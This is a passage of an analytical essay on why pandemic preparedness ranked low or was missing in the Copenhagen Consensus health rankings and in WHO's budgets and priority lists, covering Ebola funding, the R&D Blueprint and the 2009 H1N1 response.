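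In 2004, Mills and Shillcutt's *Communicable Disease Assessment* offered the panel three options: malaria control, HIV/AIDS control and stronger basic health services. Mills and Shillcutt picked the two diseases because both caused heavy losses, cost-effective measures against them were known, recent studies provided usable figures, and they already had international attention. The SARS outbreak had ended the year before, leaving almost no burden to reduce.

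The 2008 paper drew its options from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities* (2006), a reference work whose later editions included Madhav's chapters on pandemics. More than 350 people contributed to the second edition, which estimated the cost-effectiveness of 315 measures. Jamison and colleagues reduced these to seven, judging them by cost-effectiveness, "the size of the disease burden they address" and a few other considerations, such as how far a measure would protect families from ruinous medical bills. They passed over some cost-effective measures that addressed only a small share of the total burden.

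They then turned cost-effectiveness into benefit-cost ratios by valuing each DALY at $1,000, a little over twice the average yearly income in low-income countries. Tuberculosis treatment, for example, would cost $1 billion a year and avert 30 million DALYs, worth $30 billion, which gives a ratio of 30:1.

| Measure in the 2008 paper | Cost per year | DALYs saved per year | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
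| Tuberculosis treatment | $1 billion | 30 million | 30:1 |
| Cheap drugs for heart attacks | $0.2 billion | 4.5 million | 25:1 |
| Malaria prevention and treatment | $0.5 billion | 7.5 million | 20:1 |
| Childhood immunization | $1 billion | 20 million | 20:1 |
| Tobacco taxes | $1 billion | 20 million | 20:1 |
| HIV prevention | $2.5 billion | 22 million | 12:1 |
| Surgery in district hospitals | $3 billion | 30 million | 10:1 |

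The ratios are rough. The costs and DALYs in the table imply 15:1 for malaria and about 9:1 for HIV, both lower than the published figures. Jamison and colleagues called the ratios "indicative" and estimated that less favourable assumptions could cut all of them by 90%, in which case the benefits of district surgery would barely cover its costs.

A pandemic measure could be excluded for two reasons before anyone calculated its ratio. First, the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities* had no chapter on pandemics. Its chapters covered existing infections one by one, such as HIV/AIDS, malaria and diarrhoea, so the 2008 team had no pandemic estimate to carry over. Second, even with an estimate, the measure would have failed the test of burden, however cheap and effective it was. The burden figures were for 2001, so a measure that prevented pandemics would have addressed a burden of zero.

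In their section on HIV/AIDS, Jamison and colleagues wrote that no other threat to the development of the affected countries came close to the disease, except possibly nuclear weapons used on crowded areas or a pandemic like the influenza of 1918. The same sentence appears in the next disease paper, *Infectious Disease, Injury and Reproductive Health* (Jamison, Jha and colleagues, 2012). The 2012 team, which included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who later wrote a book about threats to humanity's survival, offered the panel six options, and again none was aimed at a new pandemic.

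Part of the explanation is that they mainly took the position of a government in a poor country that wants the most health for its own citizens. They acknowledged in 2008 that this led them to put less emphasis on infectious disease. They thought foreign aid donors, by contrast, had a special reason to pay for research and for stopping infections from crossing borders, since no single country has enough incentive to do either. Pandemic preparedness fits that description well, but they had already chosen the seven options mainly for national health ministries.

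### Uncertainty was acceptable for familiar diseases

Uncertainty about the benefits probably does not explain why the disease teams left pandemics out, because in 2012 they included an HIV vaccine, which nobody knew how to make.

The calculation came from an earlier project on HIV by Hecht and Jamison. The world was spending about $900 million a year on HIV vaccine research, and they asked what another $100 million a year would achieve. After interviewing vaccine experts, they assumed it would bring the vaccine forward by 0.4 to 1.0 years, from a starting estimate of 19 years. The benefit was the illness and death that people would avoid by getting the vaccine sooner. The ratio of benefits to costs ranged from 4:1 to 106:1, depending on the time saved, the discount rate and the value of a year of life. Jamison and colleagues settled on 11:1. There is still no HIV vaccine, so the 19-year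 estimate now looks optimistic.

The 2012 tuberculosis proposal also included something close to insurance. Jamison and colleagues added treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, partly because it gave some protection against a "disastrous breakout" of resistant strains. This raised the yearly cost from $1 billion to $1.5 billion while the number of deaths prevented stayed the same, which helped to lower the ratio from 30:1 to 15:1. Similarly, one reason for subsidising combined malaria drugs was to stop the parasite from becoming resistant to the best drug available.

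The team was willing to fund research with an unknown outcome and protection against a disaster that might never happen, but in each case the disease was already killing close to a million people a year or more. A vaccine platform for new viruses, or laboratories to detect them, would have required similar guesses about timing and success, without current deaths to justify making them.

### The same exercise priced rare storms

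The 2012 exercise also had a challenge on natural disasters, and its specialists used the tools that the disease papers lacked. In *Policy Options for Reducing Losses from Natural Disasters*, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2012) worked from exceedance probability curves like the one for influenza. They calculated the benefit of a safety measure as the reduction in expected annual loss.

One of their examples was a stronger roof, costing $9,200, for a $100,000 house on the Caribbean island of St. Lucia. In Canaries, the more exposed of the two towns studied, the roof's expected benefits were 1.37 times its cost over 25 years at a discount rate of 5%, but only 0.75 times its cost over ten years. Both results imply that the roof lowers the expected annual loss by about $900. In Patience, the safer town, the benefits were only 0.29 times the cost even over 25 years. This is the same kind of calculation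 as the Dutch one for influenza drugs, with the probability taken from a model of storms.

Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan then applied the method to dozens of countries. Making schools earthquake-resistant in the 35 most exposed countries would cost about $300 billion and save 250,000 lives over 50 years, or $1.2 million per life. They also assessed flood walls, stronger roofs and early warning systems. They admitted to "very simplifying assumptions", but the panel could still compare their estimates with those for vaccines and schooling.

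Epidemics were not among the disasters they covered, although their potential death toll is much larger. Noy's critical paper for the same challenge, *Investing in Disaster Risk Reduction* (2012), gives a combined death toll of 685,127 for the ten deadliest earthquakes from 1992 to 2011. On Fan, Jamison and Summers' estimate, pandemic influenza kills more people than that in an average year. On Madhav and colleagues' lower 2017 estimate, it would take about three average years to kill that many.

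Neither paper covered pandemics, because the disease specialists started from existing burdens and the disaster specialists, who did multiply losses by probabilities, covered only earthquakes, floods and storms. A low yearly death toll was not enough to keep a subject out, since the 2008 exercise included terrorism among its ten challenges. Pandemics could have had their own challenge on the same grounds.

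### What a pandemic measure might have scored

Leaving pandemic measures out of the rankings mattered only if one of them could have ranked well. A rough calculation using the 2008 method and later loss estimates suggests that one might have, though it would not easily have come first.

Fan, Jamison and Summers' estimate of 720,000 deaths a year comes to about 14 million DALYs at 20 DALYs per death, the rate the 2008 table implies for tobacco. That is about a sixth of the burden of HIV/AIDS in 2002. Suppose $1 billion a year of preparedness would cut losses from influenza pandemics by 5%, an invented figure.

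- Health: 5% of 14.4 million DALYs is 720,000 DALYs, worth $0.72 billion at $1,000 each.
- Income: 5% of the $80 billion that pandemics cost in lost income in an average year is $4 billion.
- Total: $4.72 billion of benefits for $1 billion, or 4.7:1.

If only health is counted, the measure's benefits would be worth less than its cost. If lost income is also counted, the measure would be worthwhile but would still rank below all seven options of 2008. It would have to cut losses by nearly 11% to match district surgery's benefit-cost ratio of 10:1. Counting income also favors pandemics in this comparison, because the 2008 ratios are based almost entirely on health and most of the lost income would be in richer countries.

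A low value per DALY favours measures that protect property. Noy objected that the Copenhagen method weighed replaceable property equally with irreplaceable lives, and that it set the value of a life very low. Building flood walls in all 34 of the most exposed countries would save 61,000 lives over 50 years, worth $2.4 billion at $40,000 per life. Yet the estimated benefit of spending just $75 billion on the best sites is $4.5 trillion, so nearly all of it must come from avoided damage. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan acknowledged that flood defences did best when they added up all losses in money, but earthquake-proof schools did best when they concentrated on saving lives. Pandemics destroy lives and livelihoods but not buildings, so they would place much higher in a ranking based on deaths than in one dominated by property.

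The 2012 disease team used a single value for a DALY so as not to count poor people's lives for less, but it also warned that studies of rich countries could use values about 100 times as high. A tuberculosis programme with a ratio of 20:1 at the team's value should count as 2000:1 when compared with such studies. Anyone comparing a global pandemic estimate with one of the team's ratios would need to make the same correction.

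### Critics of the rankings

Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who had led a WHO commission on health and economic development, criticised the 2004 exercise for the make-up of its panel and for its small budget. The panel consisted only of economists, a narrow group to rank responses to war, disease and climate change. The small budget pushed the choice towards cheap measures with quick results, although rich countries could afford to do more than one thing. A bigger budget would have made no difference for pandemics, though, because nobody had proposed a pandemic option for the panel to fund.

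Noy's main criticism was that the Copenhagen method did not deal properly with heavy-tailed risks. He drew on the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that when extreme catastrophes are likely enough, an ordinary comparison of average benefits and costs breaks down and the risk of catastrophe should dominate the decision. The economists Robert Pindyck and William Nordhaus thought this went too far. Noy accepted that nobody had yet found a workable and widely accepted way to treat such risks in public policy, but he wanted them to get more weight than the method gave them. His criticism would apply to pandemics too, although in 2012 the method had not been tried on them.

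The critical papers were a natural place to point out a missing option, but few people had the necessary knowledge, and the same specialists moved between roles. Ramanan Laxminarayan, who wrote the response to the 2008 paper (Laxminarayan 2008, in *Diseases*), had already summarised the cost-effectiveness results on which that paper relied, and he later co-wrote the 2012 paper. David Bloom, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, also co-wrote a critique of its successor (Bärnighausen, Bloom and Humair 2012, in *Selecting priority interventions to address infectious disease, injury and reproductive-health burdens*). Some overlap was hard to avoid, but it made critics less likely to question the starting list.

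Bloom and Laxminarayan contributed again when the Copenhagen Consensus Center assessed possible United Nations goals for the years after 2015. The Center's *Three Effective Targets for Three Deadly Diseases* announced early papers on tuberculosis, malaria and HIV/AIDS, which it described as among the deadliest infections. Bloom co-wrote the HIV/AIDS paper and Laxminarayan the malaria paper. Neither the 19 targets the Center finally recommended nor Lomborg's twelve best investments of 2023 included pandemic preparedness. The 2023 list appeared after COVID-19 and kept tuberculosis, malaria and childhood immunization.

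### The case for short lists

The organisers had a reasonable defence. Lomborg wrote that ideally they would have examined every possible challenge, but they too had limited resources. He argued more broadly that governments and donors set priorities anyway, usually without comparing costs and benefits, and that a list of the best options among those studied is better than none.

A ranking also needs figures, and these were scarce even for common diseases. Evans (2004), a department head at WHO, reviewed the first disease paper in *Comments on the Challenge Paper on Communicable Diseases*. He pointed out that some of its malaria figures measured the effect on national income, while its HIV/AIDS figures measured the value of better health, so the two were not directly comparable. HIV/AIDS control still ranked ahead under the method he trusted more. For basic health services, the paper used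 a 1993 package that combined studies from different countries without adjusting for their differences. Evans thought these numbers were out of date, but they came from the only attempt to compare a wide range of measures. The second edition of *Disease Control Priorities* was one of two projects meant to fill the gap.

The evidence on preparing poor countries for a pandemic was even thinner than the evidence on malaria. The studies of influenza drugs and vaccines that existed by 2008 covered rich countries such as the United States and Israel. Jamison and colleagues would have had to invent most of the inputs, and mixing invented ratios with measured ones in a ranking could have misled the panel.

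This defence is weaker for 2012. By then the organisers were accepting proposals that rested on expert guesses, such as when an HIV vaccine would become available. They also accepted research into cooling the planet, which Lomborg recommended as possible insurance against global warming. Noy thought benefit-cost ratios for early warning systems were hard to construct, and one estimate for Bangladesh was 558.87, yet the panel ranked such systems seventh. Specialists could have prepared a paper on pandemics to the same standard.

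### How *Disease Control Priorities* caught up

The reference series that supplied the 2008 ratios gave pandemics more space with each later edition. The first edition, in 1993, covered about 70 measures, and the second covered 315. In 2017, the third edition included two chapters on pandemics, one by Madhav and colleagues on risks and ways to reduce them, and one by Fan, Jamison and Summers on the expected loss from influenza. The fourth edition has a whole volume on pandemics, published in 2025.

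Dean Jamison led the 2008 and 2012 disease papers, which had no pandemic option, and by 2016 he was a co-author of the estimate that pandemic influenza costs the world about 0.7% of its income each year. The new estimate used expected deaths, while the earlier papers used deaths from a single year. It also valued each death at 70 to 160 years of average income. The 2008 paper had valued most adult deaths at $15,000 to $30,000, or about 35 to 70 years of income in the poorest countries. Pandemics looked larger in the new estimate mainly because expected deaths replaced a burden of zero.

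Even with the newer volume, no one could repeat the 2008 procedure for most kinds of preparedness, because the volume gives no cost per DALY for them. Its benefit-cost ratio for vaccine factories, about five or six to one, is lower than that of any of the seven measures of 2008. The comparison is rough, because the volume counts far more benefit for each death prevented. Its figures for a vaccine ready within 100 days imply savings of about $1.4 million per death prevented, including avoided economic losses.

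## How the World Health Organization set priorities

Unlike the Copenhagen panels, which divided hypothetical money, WHO had a real budget of about $4 billion every two years. It set priorities in two separate ways. Its planners allocated most of the budget to diseases and health services that needed money every year. For emergencies, WHO relied on binding international rules, expert committees and a list of research priorities, all of which had very little dedicated funding.

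### The ordinary budget

In May 2013 the World Health Assembly approved a six-year plan and a two-year budget. Both appear in *Twelfth WHO General Programme of Work 2014–2019 and Programme Budget 2014–2015* (2013), from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas. The plan's review of current health trends covers child and maternal deaths, malaria, tuberculosis, HIV, neglected tropical diseases, clean water, the supply of medicines and ageing populations. It gives recent counts for most of these but does not discuss new epidemics.

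Epidemics did have a place in the budget, under the last two headings in this table, which follows PAHO's *WHO's Programme Budget 2014-15*.

| Programme, 2014–15 | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communicable diseases | $841 million | 21.1% |
| Polio eradication | $700 million | 17.6% |
| Corporate services | $684 million | 17.2% |
| Health systems | $531 million | 13.4% |
| Health through the life course | $388 million | 9.8% |
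| Noncommunicable diseases | $318 million | 8.0% |
| Preparedness, surveillance and response | $287 million | 7.2% |
| Outbreak and crisis response | $228 million | 5.7% |

Preparedness and outbreak response together had 13% of the budget, less than polio alone. Regional figures could make preparedness's share look larger than it was. In the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Implementation of the Programme Budget* (2014), the category that includes preparedness has 45% of the region's money, but polio accounts for 36 of those percentage points and outbreak and crisis response for 4, leaving about 5% for all other preparedness.

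The WHO Regional Office for Europe described the 2014–15 budget as "based chiefly on historical expenditures". Under that method, a programme that had received little money before would start with little again, however large the threat it addressed.

WHO also published cost-effectiveness estimates through its WHO-CHOICE programme, which began in 1998. WHO-CHOICE analysts compared each measure with an imagined world in which nobody did anything about the disease, whereas economists usually compare a new measure with current practice. A vaccine that had nearly wiped out a disease would therefore still show a large benefit that a burden table would hide. The method did not help with pandemics, because taking away today's measures against a virus that does not exist yet changes nothing. An analyst would have had to add a yearly probability of a pandemic, as the Dutch stockpile study did.

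The programme's main comparisons covered diseases that cause illness and death every year, such as HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and heart disease. Its users often judged the results against a threshold of one to three times national income per person for each DALY averted. A WHO commission had suggested this threshold in 2001, and WHO staff later warned against applying it mechanically. The cost-effectiveness ratios were advice for health ministries, and according to WHO's European office they were not the main basis for WHO's own budget.

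### Donors and the burden of disease

WHO's member states pay dues, called assessed contributions, according to their wealth and population, and decide together how to spend them. The rest of the budget comes from voluntary contributions, and the donors mostly choose which programmes receive them. Dues covered only 23% of the 2014–15 budget.

Member states had created this situation by holding their dues at the same cash amount for years. WHO's resources had lost a third of their purchasing power since 2000, according to its *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), written by outside experts. By 2015, 20 donors provided more than 80% of WHO's funding, according to its *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the special session* (2015).

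The best-known test of how this money matched the world's health problems is by Stuckler, King and colleagues (2008), in *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease*. They sorted WHO's budget lines for 2006–07 into the three broad groups of the Global Burden of Disease study. The infectious group, which also includes maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions, had 56.2% of the budget. Non-communicable diseases had 7.6% and injuries 0.6%. The remaining 35.6% went to work that served no particular disease, such as management, buildings, and emergency preparedness and response. Stuckler and colleagues assumed that this money followed the same proportions:

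- Infectious group: 56.2 / 64.4 = 87%
- Non-communicable diseases: 7.6 / 64.4 = 12%
- Injuries: 0.6 / 64.4 = just under 1%

Infectious disease was heavily over-funded relative to its burden. Non-communicable diseases caused more than half of the world's deaths and received about a tenth of the money. The pattern barely changed with local needs. In the Western Pacific region, which includes China, the infectious group caused 14% of deaths and received 86% of the 2004–05 funds.

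Donors were responsible for most of the imbalance. The infectious disease group received 91% of donors' voluntary contributions and 61% of the regular budget, which member states controlled together. The difference was clearest for vaccines, which received $14.3 million from the regular budget and $512.4 million from donors.

Much of the infectious disease money was for vaccines against existing diseases, so this result does not mean that WHO spent generously on pandemics. Stuckler and colleagues also accepted that some spending should not follow burden. They thought the potential for rapid spread justified money for SARS and avian influenza, although the current burden of avian influenza was negligible and that of SARS was zero, so any spending on SARS would exceed its share of burden. They added that most infectious diseases lack this potential, so the exception would not justify the rest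 of the budget. A stronger defence of the donors is that vaccines save lives cheaply, which a comparison of budgets with burden cannot show.

### The cut to outbreak response

WHO's total budget fell by $581 million, or 13%, from $4,540 million for 2010–11 (*Financial Report for the period 2010–2011*) to $3,959 million for 2012–13 (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *WHO Programme Budget 2012-2013*). The African region's budget also fell by 13%, from $1,263 million to $1,093 million. WHO's totals do not support the fall of more than $1 billion given in an Associated Press report, which KFF summarised in *Decline In Donations, Weak U.S. Dollar Causing WHO To Cut Budget, Staff*. According to the same report, WHO was expected to lay off 300 of its staff in Geneva.

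In its 2014–15 budget, WHO cut outbreak and crisis response by 51%, from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million, the cut that later attracted most attention. It also raised the budget for noncommunicable diseases from $264 million to $318 million. These changes moved the budget in the direction that Stuckler and colleagues had wanted. Scientific American's *World Health Agency Gets a Grip on Its Budget* presented them as correcting a long-standing skew, but also quoted worries about the cut while a new influenza virus, H7N9, was spreading in China and a new coronavirus was spreading in the Middle East.

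The 51% cut explains less of WHO's slow response to the West African Ebola epidemic, which followed within a year, than the timing suggests. The outbreak and crisis line had no core funding, and WHO filled it with donations after each emergency began. The figure was closer to a forecast of future appeals than to a reserve, so halving it did not take away money WHO already held. It was still a poor forecast, since by April 2015 WHO was appealing for $283.9 million for four crises other than Ebola, in Syria, Iraq, South Sudan and the Central African Republic.

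The earlier staff cuts probably did more harm. Between 2011 and 2013, WHO's African office lost much of its outbreak team, and by the time of the WHO panel's review the team had fewer than ten people for the whole region.

### Binding rules and self-assessment

The International Health Regulations, which WHO's members revised in 2005 after SARS, set standards for handling outbreaks that apply to every country, regardless of its current disease burden. The regulations also allow WHO's Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern, on the advice of an expert committee. A declaration depends on the risk of international spread, so a disease that has killed few people can qualify.

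Enforcement was the weak point. Countries assessed their own progress, and by November 2014 only 64 reported that they had the required capacities, while 81 asked for more time and 48 did not reply. The Ebola panel called it unacceptable that nobody checked these reports. Ten years after the revision, the panel also asked WHO and the World Bank for a costed plan to build the capacities in every country.

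Countries that reported an outbreak could also expect other countries to restrict travel or trade with them. During the Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries imposed restrictions beyond what WHO had recommended, which the regulations forbid, and very few of them told WHO. A poor country that pays for a laboratory and detects a new virus early therefore risks losing trade.

### Ebola in 2014

WHO first appealed for money to fight Ebola in West Africa on 27 March 2014, and again on 10 April. Donors gave $7.0 million, most of it tied to particular purposes, but WHO could not use it until 5 June because it took time to process. In the first six months, appeals raised $26.9 million. By contrast, WHO spent $15 million in the first three weeks of the 2009 influenza pandemic.

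WHO had tried before to keep an emergency reserve. Its Executive Board set up a special fund in 1954 and last used it in 1977. A Public Health Emergency Fund, set up in 2009, held $86,000 at the end of 2014. After the 2009 pandemic, a review committee recommended a fund of at least $100 million. The World Health Assembly urged its members in 2011 to support the committee's recommendations but decided to pay for emergency work from the ordinary budget, so WHO did not have such a fund when the Ebola outbreak began.

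Money was only part of the problem. The Director-General did not declare the Ebola epidemic an international emergency until 8 August, more than four months after the first appeal. The panel found that experienced WHO staff and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had sent warnings, which either did not reach senior leaders or did not persuade them. Governments in the affected countries at first denied the scale of the epidemic. WHO's leaders were reluctant to challenge them, worried about the economic damage, and remembered the criticism of their 2009 swine flu declaration. People also expected the outbreak to be small because earlier Ebola outbreaks had been, which is a natural mistake when most outbreaks are small but a few are very large.

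The fund that the 2011 committee proposed would have released money only during a declared international emergency. Even if governments had filled it at once, the $100 million would have been unavailable until 8 August. In its own assessment, WHO wrote only that quick access to flexible funds "may" have reduced the harm.

### The reforms after Ebola

In May 2015 the World Health Assembly agreed to combine WHO's work on outbreaks and humanitarian crises in a single emergencies programme and to create a Contingency Fund for Emergencies. A Lancet article quoted in Medicus Mundi's *Who should finance WHO's work on emergencies?* put the programme's core needs at about $300 million a year and the fund's starting capital at $100 million.

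WHO's staff arrived at the $100 million by estimating the cost of responding to as many as five serious emergencies at once for six months each, or about $20 million per emergency. They based the estimate on recent emergencies rather than on the likelihood of larger ones. At the rate of spending in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, the full fund would last about 20 weeks. It was meant to cover the gap before donations arrived, and its rules excluded stockpiles and large research projects. The designers also corrected the flaw in the 2011 proposal by letting the Director-General release money without declaring an international emergency.

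Governments then paid WHO much less than it had asked for. The figures for the years before COVID-19 come from a table of contributors that WHO published.

| Year | Paid into the contingency fund |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $14.3 million |
| 2016 | $18.3 million |
| 2017 | $12.8 million |
| 2018 | $37.3 million |
| 2019 | $53.9 million |

Contributions over the five years add up to $136.6 million, but the target was a balance of $100 million, and WHO spent money as it came in. Germany supplied about a third of the total. The United States paid nothing until 2022, when it gave $50 million. WHO released nearly $9 million from the fund for COVID-19 in the first weeks of 2020, according to its *2020 Annual Report* (2021), so the fund provided the fast money that had been missing in 2014. Contributions peaked at $80.0 million in 2022. By 2025 they had fallen to $10.6 million, while WHO released nearly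 $30 million for 24 emergencies, according to WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies*.

The member states were equally unwilling to raise their dues. In 2015 the Director-General asked for a 5% increase, which would have brought in roughly $46 million over two years, but the Assembly refused.

A draft decision in a WHO document for the 2015 World Health Assembly endorsed the panel's call for outsiders to check each country's capacities. From 2016, teams of foreign and local experts carried out Joint External Evaluations in countries that volunteered, scoring areas such as laboratories and surveillance from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The scores were more credible than self-assessments and showed ministries where they were weak, but they did not measure how many deaths a better laboratory would prevent.

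### How experts scored the priority diseases

The Ebola epidemic had also exposed the lack of approved vaccines and drugs for a disease known since 1976. In May 2015, WHO's member states asked for the R&D Blueprint, a plan to speed up research on such products. It covers diseases that could cause an international emergency and that lack adequate vaccines, drugs or tests. A panel drew up a first list of priority diseases in December 2015, and WHO then developed a formal method for revising it.

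Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues (2018), in *The WHO R&D Blueprint*, describe the revision of February 2018:

1. WHO asked more than 90 experts to suggest two diseases each, which produced 20 new candidates.
2. The same experts each picked up to five of these. The six most popular joined the nine named diseases from the 2017 list.
3. A committee met in Geneva and struck out cholera, leishmaniasis, plague and West Nile virus, because other programmes or treatments already existed.
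4. Its members scored the remaining 11 on 29 factors, grouped under seven criteria.
5. The committee discussed the scores and agreed on a final list.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Human-to-human transmission | 23.87% |
| Severity or case fatality rate | 16.25% |
| Public health context of the affected area | 13.78% |
| Potential effects on society | 12.85% |
| Potential of the pathogen to evolve | 12.58% |
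| Other factors, such as geographic range and lack of immunity | 11.51% |
| Contact between people and infected animals | 9.16% |

Each expert scored every disease on each factor by moving a slider between 0 and 10. A computer program turned the answers into comparisons between each pair of diseases, averaged them across experts, and calculated a score for each disease on each factor. It then multiplied each score by the factor's weight and added up the results for each disease.

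The seven criteria include neither the number of people a disease kills now nor the yearly chance of a large outbreak. They do include factors that make an outbreak more likely, such as contact with animals, but the method adds these to the other criteria in a weighted sum. High marks for severity and social disruption can therefore make up for a low mark for transmission. Expected loss is calculated by multiplying probability by severity, so a disease that cannot spread between people has an expected pandemic loss close to zero, however deadly it is. The weighted sum suits a list of possible emergencies, some of them regional, but the scores are a poor guide to which disease might cause the next global pandemic.

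The experts disagreed so much that the score ranges for many diseases overlapped, and the committee declined to rank them. It used the scores only to identify the four weakest candidates: Rift Valley fever, chikungunya, a group of enteroviruses, and severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome, a tick-borne disease. The members quickly agreed to keep Rift Valley fever. They could not agree about the other three, which they left off the final list with a recommendation for more research.

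An earlier paper, *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018), tested the 2017 scoring by changing the weights. The same three tiers of diseases came out whether the weights were made equal, criteria were removed one at a time or individual weights were doubled. The weights therefore mattered little, but the test could not show whether the experts' opinions were right, because every version used the same opinions. The paper acknowledges that these opinions were probably biased, since the diseases with most support, including Ebola, MERS and Zika, had all caused major outbreaks recently. WHO planned to brief later committees about the problem and considered adjusting scores to offset recent events.

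The 2018 committee also preferred specific diseases to families of viruses. The 2017 list had included MERS and "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases (such as SARS)". The 2018 list named MERS and SARS as its only coronavirus diseases, and the committee moved other dangerous coronaviruses to a group to be watched. Less than two years later, a new virus of that kind caused COVID-19. The change probably did little harm, because the new virus was closely related to the SARS virus and research on SARS and MERS still applied to it.

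### Disease X

The best-known entry on the 2018 list was "Disease X", meaning a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. It can also mean a known pathogen that has become more contagious or more deadly. News reports such as Healio's *WHO prioritizes 'Disease X' in R&D blueprint* (2018) drew attention to it in February 2018, but WHO had defined the term in 2017 and put it on its website that March.

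The committee could not score Disease X because an unknown virus has no fatality rate or animal host to compare. WHO included it to encourage research that would be useful against many diseases, such as ways to make vaccines quickly for a new virus. It is the only entry on WHO's priority lists for a disease with no cases.

WHO attached neither a probability nor a death toll to Disease X, but others later supplied their own figures. In 2024 the World Economic Forum's website said WHO had warned that Disease X could kill 20 times as many people as COVID-19. The four critics in International Health Policies could not find any such statement by WHO and traced the figure to a newspaper article. The article had apparently divided 50 million deaths from the 1918 influenza by an outdated count of 2.5 million COVID-19 deaths. The Forum has since removed the claim.

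### Few deaths or great potential?

The same critics object that the diseases named on the list have killed very few people. Only Ebola has killed more than 10,000 in one outbreak, and SARS and MERS have killed about 800 each. Tuberculosis kills more than 3,500 people a day, so it matches the toll of the whole West African Ebola epidemic in just over three days. Yet tuberculosis is not on the list, as ContagionLive's *WHO Sets Disease Priorities for 2018; Tuberculosis Once Again Not Included* (2018) reported.

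The priority list in WHO's Research and Development Blueprint covers diseases that could cause an emergency and for which medical tools are lacking. The *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018) states that tuberculosis, malaria, HIV/AIDS and influenza fall outside the list because they already have control programmes, research funding or established routes to approval, though they remain major problems and need more research. WHO left them out to avoid duplicating work, so the list is not evidence that WHO considered Ebola more important than malaria.

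This addresses the complaint about tuberculosis, but not the broader question of opportunity cost. A donor with $100 million for research still has to choose between listed and unlisted diseases. Having a programme is also only a rough sign that a disease has adequate tools, since doctors still rely on a tuberculosis vaccine that is about a century old.

Later simulations by Madhav and colleagues allow a rough test of the objection. They put the average yearly death toll from Ebola and similar viruses in Africa at about a thirtieth of malaria's, and even that looks high against the historical record. On these figures the critics are right about the haemorrhagic fevers, which make up a large part of the list, though research on them could still be good value if so little exists that a small sum would achieve a lot. The same simulations put the yearly toll from coronaviruses above malaria's,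 although these viruses had killed about 1,600 people in their two known outbreaks when the committee met.

Influenza has an even larger toll in the simulations, but the Blueprint's rules exclude it. WHO had separate programmes for influenza. But neither the list nor the budget used expected deaths, so nobody at WHO had to compare its spending on influenza with its spending on Ebola, or either with its spending on malaria.

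## When alarm moved the money

In the 2000s, rich countries spent far more on pandemic influenza than WHO could. They feared H5N1, an avian influenza virus that rarely infected people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Doshi (2009), in *How should we plan for pandemics?*, put US preparedness spending at over $7 billion, close to four years of WHO's entire budget. A different influenza virus caused the 2009 pandemic, which was mild. Some doctors and researchers then argued that governments had spent too much.

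### From 2 million deaths to 150 million

On 29 September 2005 the United Nations made David Nabarro, a British public health expert at WHO, its coordinator for avian and human influenza. He told reporters he was nearly certain that a pandemic would come soon and said it could kill between 5 million and 150 million people, according to CIDRAP News (2005), a University of Minnesota news service. WHO distanced itself from the figure the next day and gave a range of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths, The Irish Times reported in *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m*. A WHO spokesman called 7.4 million "the most reasoned position", according to The Independent, which also found scientists' predictions ranging from under 2 million to 360 million deaths.

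These figures showed how bad a pandemic might be, but not how likely each outcome was. Nabarro was nearly certain that a pandemic of some kind would come, but only one of the rarest would kill 150 million people. On Madhav and colleagues' curve, a pandemic that kills at least a million people is about ten times as likely in any year as one that kills at least 100 million. A listener who heard both statements together could easily have mistaken the worst case for the expected one. Doshi similarly complained that officials who kept repeating that a pandemic was a question of when, not if, made the next one sound both very likely and very destructive.

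WHO's lower range had the opposite fault. By Fan, Jamison and Summers' estimate, a country that prepared for no more than 7.4 million deaths would have been unready for the pandemics that account for nearly all of the expected cost.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

On 21 April 2009 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon called swine flu, in two patients who had already recovered. Five days later, with 20 known American cases and no deaths, the government declared a public health emergency. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June.

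Some early evidence was frightening. Doctors in Mexico described 899 hospital patients with the virus, of whom 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. But people in hospital are the sickest of those infected, so such figures are a poor guide to the average case. Kelly (2011), in *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive*, put the share of infected people who died at 0.01–0.03%, about the same as for seasonal influenza. In August 2009 advisers to the American president described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of deaths.

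The 2009 pandemic was less mild for younger people. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, and a working-age adult was 12 times as likely to die of influenza as in a typical season. The pandemic would therefore look worse measured by years of life lost than by deaths.

Doshi thought that fear had also distorted the data, an effect he called "concern bias". In the week after the American declaration, laboratory reports on respiratory samples rose nearly sevenfold, because worried people sought tests and doctors ordered them. Some laboratories tested mainly the samples most likely to contain the new virus, which made it seem to cause a larger share of illness than it did. Swedish laboratories tested 79 travellers with influenza symptoms after visits to the United States or Mexico and found the new virus in only four.

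By June 2010, governments were trying to get out of their vaccine contracts and billions of dollars' worth of antivirals lay unused in warehouses, according to *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010).

### The argument of Bonneux and Van Damme

Luc Bonneux, an epidemiologist in The Hague, and Wim Van Damme, a professor of public health in Antwerp, had argued against the stockpiles since 2006. They called the scare over avian influenza an "iatrogenic pandemic of panic", meaning one caused by the medical profession. After swine flu, they judged the plans to control both threats "largely a waste of money" in *Preventing iatrogenic pandemics of panic. Do it in a NICE way* (2010).

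*Health is more than influenza* (2011) argued that planners had stopped weighing risks and were thinking only about the worst case. People who believe a danger is overwhelming, it said, act at once, without waiting for information or asking what else the money could do. But health budgets are limited, so "if resources buy lives, wasting resources wastes lives".

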